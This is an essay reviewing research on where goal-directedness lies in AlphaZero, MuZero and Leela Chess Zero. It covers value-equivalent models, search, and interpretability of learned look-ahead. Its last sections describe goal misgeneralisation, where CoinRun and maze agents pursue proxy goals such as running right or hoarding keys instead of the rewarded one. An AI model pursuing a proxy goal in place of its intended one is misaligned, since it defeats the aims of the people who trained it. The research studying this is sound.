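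Training starts from a position in a recorded game and runs the model forward through the next five moves of that game. At each step it compares the model's predicted policy, value and reward with targets. The policy and value targets are the same as AlphaZero's, and the reward target is the reward the program received. The reward matters in Atari video games, where the program scores points throughout. Chess, shogi and Go give no reward before the end, so Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward term and used the value target to represent the result. None of the targets includes the positions of the pieces, so the hidden state can encode the board in any way that helps to predict the policy and the value.

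MuZero's search also gives terminal positions no special treatment, unlike AlphaZero's. It always uses the network's value, so it can continue past checkmate into moves that could never happen. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network to give the same value however far the line continues after the end of the game. MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the position on the board. Deeper in the search, nothing forbids an illegal move, but the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. In chess, the network also receives the last 100 positions, compared with 8 for AlphaZero, so that it can predict draws correctly.

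A trained MuZero therefore imagines the future with no exact rules and no coded win condition. If a programmer changed the score for checkmate, the program's moves would stay the same until it trained again, even one move from mate. Despite this, it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. A program needs some source of foresight to play this way, but evidently it doesn't need a coded rules engine, and the apparent aim of winning survives when a learned model takes the engine's place. (A real engine still runs MuZero's training games and matches, and scores them.)

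The two-players argument is harder to apply to MuZero. The argument relied on the engine working the same way regardless of who wins. MuZero's model learned what follows each move through training based only on game results and the search's choices, so some of the goal may be in the model.

### Whether the learned model is still neutral

The theory of value equivalence makes this question precise. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the standard way of working out how good a position is. Take a policy π and a function v that gives each position a number. One step of planning then replaces the number for position s with this average:

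(Tπ v)(s) = average of [r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

The average is over the moves a that the policy might make and the positions s′ that might follow. The factor γ discounts later rewards and is 1 in board games. A model is value equivalent to the real game, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if the model and the game give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

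Suppose a move leads to a position worth 0.4 to White, with White a pawn ahead. A faulty model instead predicts a position with level pawns and more active pieces, also worth 0.4. The error does no harm when planning with this v. But if we add a second function that counts White's extra pawns, the real position gives 1 and the predicted one gives 0, so the model no longer qualifies. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of qualifying models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only a perfect model is left, which qualifies for every choice of policies and functions.

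AlphaZero's engine is neutral in this sense because it is correct for every way of scoring positions, so it can be used for any aim stated in terms of positions. A learned model is guaranteed to work only for the aims it was fitted to and some close relatives. Grimm and colleagues show that a model equivalent for some functions is also equivalent for any weighted sum of them. Since minus v is such a sum, a model that is good enough for planning to win is, for the same policies, also good enough for planning to lose, but not necessarily for planning to keep one's pawns.

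A learned model might lose distinctions that don't affect the score. In chess, a stalemate and a draw with only the two kings left are both worth 0 under classical scoring, and no further play changes that, so a learned model can give them the same hidden state. If the programmers then decided to count stalemate as a win, a coded engine would still tell the two positions apart and could apply the new score at once. The learned model might no longer have the information needed to apply it.

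*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give the correct long-run value for each policy. Many different models can meet this requirement even when it covers every possible policy, because a model can be wrong about features that never affect the value, such as the background of an image. Planning perfectly with any of these models still yields the best policy in the real environment. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training minimises an upper bound on the error in this kind of equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a value-equivalent model a "task-relevant misspecification", because its values are correct even where its predicted observations are wrong.

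So the win condition has shaped MuZero's model, but the model doesn't rank one result above another. The dynamics function processes White's and Black's moves in the same way, and the value output and the search rank them. Similarly, a map for lorry drivers may mark low bridges and leave out footpaths, which limits who can use it, but it doesn't specify a destination. The separation between model and goal is less clear in Atari games, where the dynamics function also predicts the points for each action and so contains a learned copy of part of the scoring.

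The guarantee about best policies depends on covering every deterministic policy. If one is missing, it may be the best one, and the model may evaluate it incorrectly. MuZero's training data come only from policies it has followed.

### How MuZero's model handles unfamiliar play

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts reward. The researchers trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given series of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real environment gave.

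They first tested each model on the agent's own way of playing, which should be the easiest case. Predictions one or a few steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew steadily with the number of steps, up to the longest horizons of 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, so even in this case the models were not fully value equivalent.

Next they ranked every possible series of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's errors were larger for less likely series. They also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Models were most accurate for the policy from their own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies, so a search that used an early model could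 miss good play because the model undervalued it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps were too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

In the last experiments, which tested planning, He and colleagues replaced the value output with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model's own predictions. They then ran the search with and without guidance from the policy output, and repeated both with the real environment in place of the learned model.

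| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy output | Works to some degree, far worse than with the real environment | Fails completely | Fails completely |
| With the policy output | Better than the policy output alone, given enough passes | Better than the policy output alone, given enough passes | No better than the policy output alone |

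In a study of MuZero, He and colleagues found that the policy output both suggests promising moves and keeps the search where the model is accurate. It does this by steering the search toward familiar moves, which are the ones the model learned from. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the model's prediction errors were smaller along lines the search explored with the policy output's guidance than along lines it explored without it. He and colleagues suggest that MuZero's success may owe less to planning with the model than to the model's help in representing values and policies.

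These results come from small single-player tasks, and a board game could turn out differently. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 10 seconds a move after training it with about 0.1 seconds a move, and it still did as well as a search with the perfect simulator. However, the policy output guided MuZero's search, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle moves that the policy output disfavours. The measure used by He and colleagues also can't transfer directly to chess, because it adds up predicted rewards and MuZero isn't trained to predict rewards in chess.

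If the findings do carry over, they qualify the result about planning to lose. Both sides try to win in MuZero's training games, so those games contain few lines in which a player exposes its own king on purpose. If someone reversed the sign of every value in a trained chess MuZero so that it played to be checkmated, its search would head for those lines, where its model would be least reliable. AlphaZero's rules engine would still return the correct position after every such move, although its evaluator would have just as little experience of judging those positions.

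## Whether the search procedure carries the goal

A program that plays chess to get checkmated can run the same search as one that plays to win, which is the main problem for the view that the search carries the goal. But AlphaZero's search also picks the move by comparing where the moves lead, and that is most of what we mean when we say a player is trying to win.

### How the search chooses between moves

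At each step of a pass, the search takes the move for which this sum is highest:

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Q is the average score of the lines that have gone through the move, and P is the probability the policy output gave the move. "Visits" counts how often the search has tried this move, and "total visits" counts how often it has tried any move from the same position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

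Suppose that c = 1 and the network gives move X a probability of 0.7 and move Y a probability of 0.1. But the lines through X have averaged 0.10, and those through Y have averaged 0.30.

| Visits to X | Visits to Y | Sum for X | Sum for Y | Next move to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.7 × 2/4 = 0.45 | 0.30 + 0.1 × 2/2 = 0.40 | X |
| 5 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.7 × 2.45/6 = 0.39 | 0.30 + 0.1 × 2.45/2 = 0.42 | Y |
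| 80 | 20 | 0.10 + 0.7 × 10/81 = 0.19 | 0.30 + 0.1 × 10/21 = 0.35 | Y |

If the averages stayed fixed, Y would take the lead after six total visits, and the search would never reach the split in the last row. A real search could reach it because the averages change, and Y may have scored badly until the search found the continuation that makes it good.

With fixed averages and no other moves to consider, a search of 800 passes would visit X about 96 times and Y about 704 times. Y gets about seven times as many visits as X, even though the network's suggestions favored X by seven to one. Those suggestions determine where the search starts, but later visits depend increasingly on the estimated results.

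### The case for the search

In an example from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), the network may at first rank a move that wins a pawn above the others. The search then finds that the opponent has a dangerous reply, lowers its estimate for the move and visits a safer one more often.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured how far the search can override the network. They collected chess puzzles in which the policy output of Leela Chess Zero ranks a wrong move first, although an earlier stage of the network's computation ranks the right move first. They then ran the kind of search that Leela uses in its training games. The right move received 93.1 per cent of the visits on average, and it had the most visits in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. The choice of puzzles favours the search somewhat, because the researchers kept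 only those where the network would find the rest of the solution given the first move.

The search is the only part of the program that compares moves by what would follow them. The policy output gives each move a probability without making that comparison, and the evaluator takes one position at a time, with no access to the alternatives. If having a goal means choosing actions because of it, the search is the best candidate for the part that carries the goal.

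The search also gives the program some continuity from one move to the next. When Braun's program plays a move, it keeps the part of the tree below that move and continues the next search from there. The line of play that justified a sacrifice is therefore still in the tree when the program has to follow it up. This may partly explain why the program seemed to Sadler to have a consistent purpose.

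### The same search with a different score

Silver and colleagues list what a programmer would have to replace for AlphaGo Zero to learn a different game. The list includes the rules of Go, the scoring of finished games, the grid that represents the board, and the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. It does not include the method of choosing moves. They did tune the search settings for Go, but this affects how effectively the search maximises its scores and doesn't determine which outcomes score well.

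Braun discounted distant results so that a quick win would score higher than a slow one. He kept the same selection rule, which now used the discounted scores, but he could not show that the change helped. A program designed to seek long games could use the opposite discount, and one designed to seek draws could score them at +1.

The search does contain two assumptions about what the players want. The first is that a higher score is better. A programmer could reverse this assumption by putting a minus sign in front of Q, and AlphaZero would then play to lose. But multiplying every score by −1 instead would produce the same moves, so the scores and the direction of the search define an aim only in combination.

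The second assumption is that the players' interests are opposed, so the search reverses the sign of a score between White's moves and Black's. If a programmer removed this reversal, the search would look for lines in which Black helps White to win. The search therefore specifies that the players have opposite goals, but not what those goals are.

### Whether pursuit without an aim is goal-directedness

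To test whether the search carries the goal, suppose every leaf and every finished game scores 0 and everything else stays the same. Q is then 0 for every move, so only the second term of the selection rule has any effect. The search visits moves roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network gives them. It tries X about seven times as often as Y, and the program plays X, which it could have picked from the policy output without searching. If the network also gave every move the same probability, the visits would be spread evenly and the program would have no basis for choosing between moves.

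The search is not goal-directed by itself, because its choices serve no outcome until it is given a score. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes one way of choosing moves and returns a better one. Here, "better" means better according to the scores the search receives.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the search contributes nothing to goal-directedness. A barrister will argue for either side of a case, and without a client she has nothing to argue. Once she has one, we say that she is trying to win, and it would be odd to say this of the client's written instructions. The search has a similar claim to the trying, though it has no claim to the aim. (The comparison flatters the search, because a barrister also has reasons of her own for taking a case.)

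An effective search makes a program good at pursuing whatever its scores reward, including something its designers didn't intend. This general ability matters to anyone asking what a program could be made to do, but identifying AlphaZero's current goal requires looking at its scores.

### How much strength the search adds

Researchers usually measure a program's strength with an Elo rating, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. In the 2017 tests of AlphaGo Zero, with five seconds a move, the full program had a rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. This was still close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015 using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors.

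In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested AlphaZero and Leela on chess with search on and off. They also tested the value output alone, by playing the move that leads to the position with the best estimate. The table adds Braun's 2026 results.

| Program | Policy output alone | Value output alone | With search | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
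| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | – | 5,185 | 5 seconds a move |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 | 400 passes a move |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 | 400 passes a move |
| Braun's chess program | 1,658 | – | 3,251 | 100,000 passes a move |

The studies used different scales, so only the AlphaZero and Leela rows can be fairly compared with each other. In every row, the search adds hundreds of points or more. It makes the program much better at winning without changing its goal. The stronger play would also raise the program's MEG with respect to winning.

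Playing by the value output alone is already a one-move search, since the program compares the positions that its legal moves lead to. AlphaZero scored 215 points higher this way than when playing by the policy output, and Leela scored 126 points higher. The full search added another 478 and 440 points, respectively. In 97.0 per cent of the puzzles used by Sandmann and colleagues, Leela's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move its policy output preferred, so comparing the two positions would have been enough to reject the wrong move.

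A single line of code that picks the highest of about 30 estimates can also make the program choose by outcomes, which weakens the argument that the search procedure is responsible. The rest of the search, with its thousands of imagined positions, mostly improves the estimates being compared.

Those improvements also get smaller as the search gets longer. In Braun's tests, searching with 100 passes a move added about 800 rating points over the policy output alone. Going from 100 to 1,000 passes added 469 points, from 1,000 to 10,000 added 189, and from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137. These figures are approximate because each match had only 100 games and the longer searches also examined more positions in parallel.

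A poor network limits how well the search can play. Braun trained a second network, with about a thirteenth as many parameters, to imitate the first. With 100,000 passes per move it was rated 2,873, about the same as the larger network with 1,000 passes. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, Silver and colleagues kept the search the same and changed the network's design. A newer type of network added over 600 rating points, and combining the policy and value outputs in one network added around 600 more.

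Even without search, a good network can beat a weaker program that uses it. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that search adds about 310 points to the chess network ChessLFM but makes each move take about 30 times as long. Two of the three CHSM8 networks, using no search, are still 50 to 70 points ahead of ChessLFM with search. In the tutorial *Training a Connect Four Agent*, a trained network that plays its most probable move ends up significantly stronger than a program that uses minimax, the kind of search Stockfish's is based on.

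Playing well with a search also doesn't make an agent good at planning in general. In *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, an AlphaZero program played four-in-a-row strongly but failed 93 per cent of a set of puzzles from the game. The researchers improved its accuracy by 15 per cent by adding features of human evaluation to its policy and value outputs, which are the suggestions and scores that the search uses.

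### Why AlphaGo needed a network to suggest moves

DeepMind's tests of the original AlphaGo, published in 2016, raise a question about what the search and the network each contribute. AlphaGo scored leaf positions with a value network and quick playouts, while a separate policy network suggested moves. DeepMind switched these components off in different combinations and found that the program was much stronger with the policy network than without it.

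A contributor to an online forum found it surprising that adding the policy network made the program better at winning. The value network and the playouts estimate the consequences of moves, which seems to be all a program needs to maximise its chance of winning. The policy network had only learned which moves strong human players tend to make.

The most convincing replies were about the limited time for search. A Go board has 361 points, and AlphaGo could not follow up every move in the few seconds it had. One participant noted that in a position from DeepMind's paper, the policy network gave the move that turned out best a probability of 35 per cent, over 100 times what it would get if all moves were treated as equally likely. Another pointed out that the moves most worth examining aren't always those that look most likely to win, because a player should also check the kind of move that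 usually fails but occasionally wins the game.

The comparison also understates how much the search depends on suggested moves, because the versions without the policy network still used a simpler predictor based on local patterns. Some participants thought enough extra search would make up for the missing network, but nobody in the discussion had tested this.

If the replies are right, pursuing a goal includes deciding what to think about. In AlphaGo, a network that never compares outcomes largely determined which moves the search examined. The division between choosing moves to examine and comparing outcomes is less sharp in AlphaZero, because its policy output predicts where a search would spend its time. In both programs, the search depends on network output to choose which moves to examine as well as to score positions.

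### Strong chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, producing about 15 billion estimates. They trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

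The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. The researchers suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games but programs play on, because the two groups rarely meet, which makes their ratings hard to compare, and because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites this gap of about 600 points as a reason not to rely on any single measure of strength.

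Puzzle scores can also be a poor guide to playing strength. The largest network solved 95.4 per cent of the test puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6 per cent, but the network's tournament rating was 171 points lower. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, one change to the training gave the highest puzzle accuracy of any self-play run but did not improve playing strength.

For most of a game, this program seems to play for a win as much as AlphaZero does. The difference appears when it is winning easily. Stockfish's estimates gave every forced mate a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty, so several moves could share the top score. The program has no record of its earlier moves, and it sometimes switched between ways of winning without completing any. Some of these games ended in a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the problem by using Stockfish's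 search to finish the game when the program's top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 per cent.

This failure was partly due to the scores, which did not favour the shorter mate, so it may not show that a program needs a search to carry a plan through. Programs with a search can also fail to finish. An earlier version of Braun's program searched less deeply in long endgames and left them out of its main training data, and in the worst period 27 to 32 per cent of its games reached the length limit. He fixed this by restoring the endgames and changing several other settings along with the search depth, so he could not say how much the deeper search had helped.

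Networks without search have improved since 2024. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela had played against itself. It reached a rating of 2,374 with its policy output and 2,466 when it compared the estimated values of the resulting positions, while DeepMind's largest network has 2,299 on the same scale. *CHSM8* rates DeepMind's networks higher, at about 2,400 to 2,580, but on a different scale, measured against Stockfish. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another Leela network, playing without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. This is weak evidence that the network plays at grandmaster level, since grandmasters are several hundred points stronger than that player.

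The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, but these come from a list for computer programs and can't be compared with Lichess ratings. When Monroe and colleagues put their network into the full Leela engine, which uses search, the engine beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer knockout tournament.

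So a program can still play to win without its search, although it plays less well. By the intervention test, this is evidence against the search being the part that fixes the goal. But all these strong networks learned from a search before they played without one. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on Stockfish's estimates, AlphaZero's policy output was trained on the visit counts from its own search, and Monroe and colleagues trained theirs on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions for each move. Monroe and colleagues also found that changing the type of network that had played those games made almost no difference to the new network's strength. They concluded that the strength of the searching player mattered far more than the network inside it.

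## Whether the trained network carries the goal

A network that has learned from a search can play to win without searching or consulting a coded win condition. Whatever directs its moves towards checkmate must then be in its parameters. But the network has two outputs, and the reasons for thinking that an output carries the goal are different for each.

### Estimating and preferring

The value output estimates who will win, much as a bookmaker does for a football match, and a bookmaker can set accurate odds without caring about the result. A value of 0.8 for White is good or bad news depending on whether a player wants White to win or lose. A system prefers an outcome only if it is disposed to choose what leads to it, and the value output doesn't choose anything.

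Leela's value output reflects the player's likely mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues tested it on their 8,648 puzzles in which the policy output ranks a wrong move first. Each puzzle has a clearly best move, but the value output gave the player to move an average winning chance of only 21.6 per cent before that move was played, compared with 75.6 per cent afterwards. They then averaged the estimates for the positions after every legal move, weighting each by the probability the policy output gave that move. The result was 23.0 per cent, close to the original estimate.

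The value output therefore roughly forecasts what will happen if the policy output picks the next move, mistakes included. A forecast should account for those mistakes, but that makes it a poor guide to what a player wants, because someone trying to win prefers the winning line even if she is likely to miss it.

### Habit in the policy output

The policy output learned to rank moves from the visit counts of earlier searches, not from the results of games. It looks more like a preference because a program can play its top-ranked move. Its dependence on search is especially clear in the network that Leela's developers released. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation*, they trained it on stored records of self-play, so its policy output only imitates the searches in those records.

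A network can play to win with no search and no win condition available because it learned to reproduce moves picked by a search that the win condition guided. Such play may be a habit, and a habit can continue after it stops serving the purpose it was formed for. People who have moved house, for example, still reach for the light switch where it was in their old home.

When the win condition is reversed, the policy output keeps favouring the same moves until the network is retrained, so it looks more like a habit than the pursuit of a goal. Another test is to keep the goal but change the situation so that familiar moves stop working. Something that pursues a goal should then find new ways to reach it.

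Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move in about 528 million positions. They had first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then compared the network's moves with Stockfish's in positions like these and in other unfamiliar ones.

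| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Two kings, 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network did almost as well on puzzles with unusual pieces as on ordinary ones, so it had not just memorised positions. The low figure for first choices in the shuffled starting positions means little, because many opening moves are about equally good. On the boards full of knights, the network's moves were mostly legal but rarely good by Stockfish's standard. However, these boards can have a hundred or more legal moves, and White is so far ahead that a move outside the top ten may still win. In full games of chess variants, Mészáros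 and colleagues found that the network adapted in some basic ways but was weaker than programs that search.

One of those variants, Horde, also changes the goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing everything. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde because it is built to pursue checkmate. The network can play it because it produces a move for any board, but its input can't indicate that Black's goal is different. Horde is also a weak test of whether the network can adopt a new goal, because capturing undefended pawns is usually good in ordinary chess too.

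These results place the network somewhere between a fixed habit and a flexible pursuit of checkmate. Behaviour alone doesn't show how the network picks its moves, so several researchers have examined its internal workings.

### Looking ahead without a search

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the policy output of Leela's network, run without search, depends on future moves.

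The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept those where they thought looking ahead would matter most. They dropped every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent, because such puzzles might be solvable by rules of thumb. They also required Leela to give each correct move a probability of at least 50 per cent, and the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

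In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues call these the first, second and third moves. A network could learn to play the knight move because the position resembles others where such a sacrifice worked. If the network looks ahead instead, its choice of the first move should depend on information about the third.

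Leela's network is a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists through 15 layers. Components called attention heads carry information from one square's list to another's.

To find out which squares mattered, the researchers used a method called activation patching:

1. They made a copy of the puzzle with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the right first move. They chose changes that the smaller network barely reacted to, so that the reason would not be obvious.
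2. They ran Leela on both versions and stored the activations.
3. They ran it on the original again, but in one layer they replaced one square's activations with those from the altered version.
4. They measured how much less Leela now favoured the right first move.

If the replacement has a large effect, the activations on that square held information that the choice depended on. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The comparison used whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. That effect was equivalent to a cut from 50 to about 37 per cent.

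They also found an attention head that often carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. They blocked this connection by setting one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a cut from 50 to 18 per cent in the probability the network gives the correct move. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in the same head to zero had a much smaller effect.

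Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. The researchers stopped these heads from passing on information about what the piece could do after its third move. In the example, the network could still use the fact that the rook goes to h4, but the heads for rook moves could no longer pass on what it attacks from there. In 60 per cent of the puzzles, this reduced the network's preference for the right first move by at least as much as in the previous experiment.

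Finally, they used a probe, a small separate model trained to extract a particular piece of information from the activations. It predicted where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters reached only 15 per cent, so most of the information came from what Leela had learned.

The experiments are strong evidence against the simplest kind of habit, in which the network matches a position to a move without computing anything about what follows. They are weaker evidence about ordinary play, because the puzzles are about 2.5 per cent of the original set, and in 83 per cent of them the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In the other puzzles the effects were generally much weaker, and blocking the single connection did less than blocking the rest of the head. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play in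 each puzzle, and they note that they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which is what they would call search.

### Several moves and more than one line

A year later, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth. Probes found less information about later moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than on an untrained network. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified also carried information back from the fifth move. It mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while a different head was more active in other lines.

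Cruz also made a comparison that the earlier study had left out, using 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, A and B, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. When he disrupted the activations for the landing square of line B's third move, Leela often became more likely to start line A. Disrupting those for line A's third move likewise often made Leela more likely to start line B. The network's choice between the two first moves therefore depended on what came later in both lines.

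This is closer to what a search does, but the network could produce Cruz's result without comparing outcomes. The probabilities in the policy output have to add up to 100 per cent, so lowering B's probability raises A's even if the network processes the two lines separately. This simpler explanation fits his finding that the attention head seemed to handle the lines independently.

AlphaZero's search also picks the move with the most visits, but those visits depend on the scores of the positions that follow, whereas the policy output only needs to predict the visits. Nobody has shown that Leela's network gives each line something like an expected result and then picks the better line. Cruz himself says he can't tell whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

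The claim that the network plans is therefore partly right, because the network uses information about several future moves, and about more than one line, to choose its next move. It is not yet known whether the network chooses a line because that line wins.

### When the network overrides its look-ahead

Sandmann and colleagues measured how the network ranked moves at each layer by passing that layer's activations through the policy output without the contributions of later layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. If the network chose moves because of where they lead, we would expect it to follow its look-ahead when the look-ahead finds a win, and in these puzzles it doesn't.

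In one of these puzzles, the winning move is a rook sacrifice. The tenth layer gave it a probability of 88 per cent, but the final layer gave it only 12 per cent and ranked two quieter rook moves higher. The value output, however, gave a 97.9 per cent chance of winning after the sacrifice and less than 1 per cent after either quieter move.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working. A probe could still read where the third move would land with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on puzzles the network solved. To see whether the look-ahead mattered, they took puzzles where the right move was still in first place one layer before the end and patching had shown signs of look-ahead. Blocking the single connection knocked the right move out of first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with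 9.8 per cent when they blocked the rest of the head.

A preference for safe play seems to have overridden the look-ahead. The right move began a line with a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers measured safety with terms from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and the opponent's threats. The last few layers increasingly favoured moves that scored well on these terms.

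To test whether this preference was the cause, they changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, but got 129 wrong that it had originally solved. Random changes of the same kind helped much less.

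Part of the network can find a forced checkmate while the network plays a different move. This is a problem for the view that the network carries the goal by planning, because finding a plan inside a network doesn't show that the plan decides what the network does.

But the override isn't evidence that the network lacks the goal of winning. A cautious human player may distrust a sacrifice and choose a quieter move, and we would still say that she wants to win. Safe moves are usually better, and the final layer, which causes much of the override, also makes the network play much better. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the complete network was rated 2,268 and the version without the last layer 1,670. The look-ahead and the preference for safety both usually help the network win, but in these puzzles they conflict.

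### The agent that ran past the coin

In the Leela studies, everything the network learned had some connection with winning. A network can also learn to pursue something that merely accompanied its reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Their agent was a network that chose each action from the screen image, with no search.

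The agent's only reward was a reward of 10 for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. In tests with the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation, but appears to use them for a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. This differs from getting stuck or dying because the situation is unfamiliar. In every training level, going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either goal. When the experimenters placed the coin at a random position in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably.

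They found something similar in a maze game in which an agent uses keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training, chests were twice as common as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the experimenters made keys twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, treating keys as a goal in themselves although half of them were useless.

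The most relevant experiment for AlphaZero compared an agent's policy output with its value output, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The value estimate rose near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it across 950 images. The experimenters then replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could pass through. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

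The value output had therefore learned to rate the place by the wall highly instead of the coin, while the policy output had learned to go right. So we can't infer an agent's goal from its value output alone, even when the same training produced both outputs. Only the policy output picked the actions in CoinRun, but AlphaZero's search uses both outputs, so a disagreement like this would affect its play differently.

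### What later studies found in CoinRun

Later work suggests that the coin was never the CoinRun agent's goal, even before the coin moved. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels. A baseline got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked at the agent's internal state and found signs that the agent didn't represent the coin at all. They had hoped that the agent could use this state to ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar levels, but with methods based on it, the agent asked only after making a mistake.

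More varied training seems to fix the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team repeated the CoinRun experiment but placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level. The agent then went to the coin wherever it was in the test levels. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such results from an agent's training history. It proposes that a few hidden quantities that change during training can explain the goals of agents trained to pursue one object, or first one and then another. Psychologists explain how animals learn associations in a similar way.

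It is less clear whether going right was a goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) supports the idea that such agents competently pursue a substitute goal. Its agents that did badly on the real reward did well on a substitute goal that had played no part in their training. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether a goal-seeking model explains an agent's path better than a model of arbitrary fixed behaviour does. An example of goal misgeneralisation in a small grid world passed easily.

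However, *CoinRun* also describes an agent that had reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it forever, with the coin in view behind it. A simple rule such as "go right and jump over things" explains this better than a goal of reaching the end of the level, which the agent had already achieved. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can happen without an internal process of optimisation, and that they have not shown that the agent learned one.

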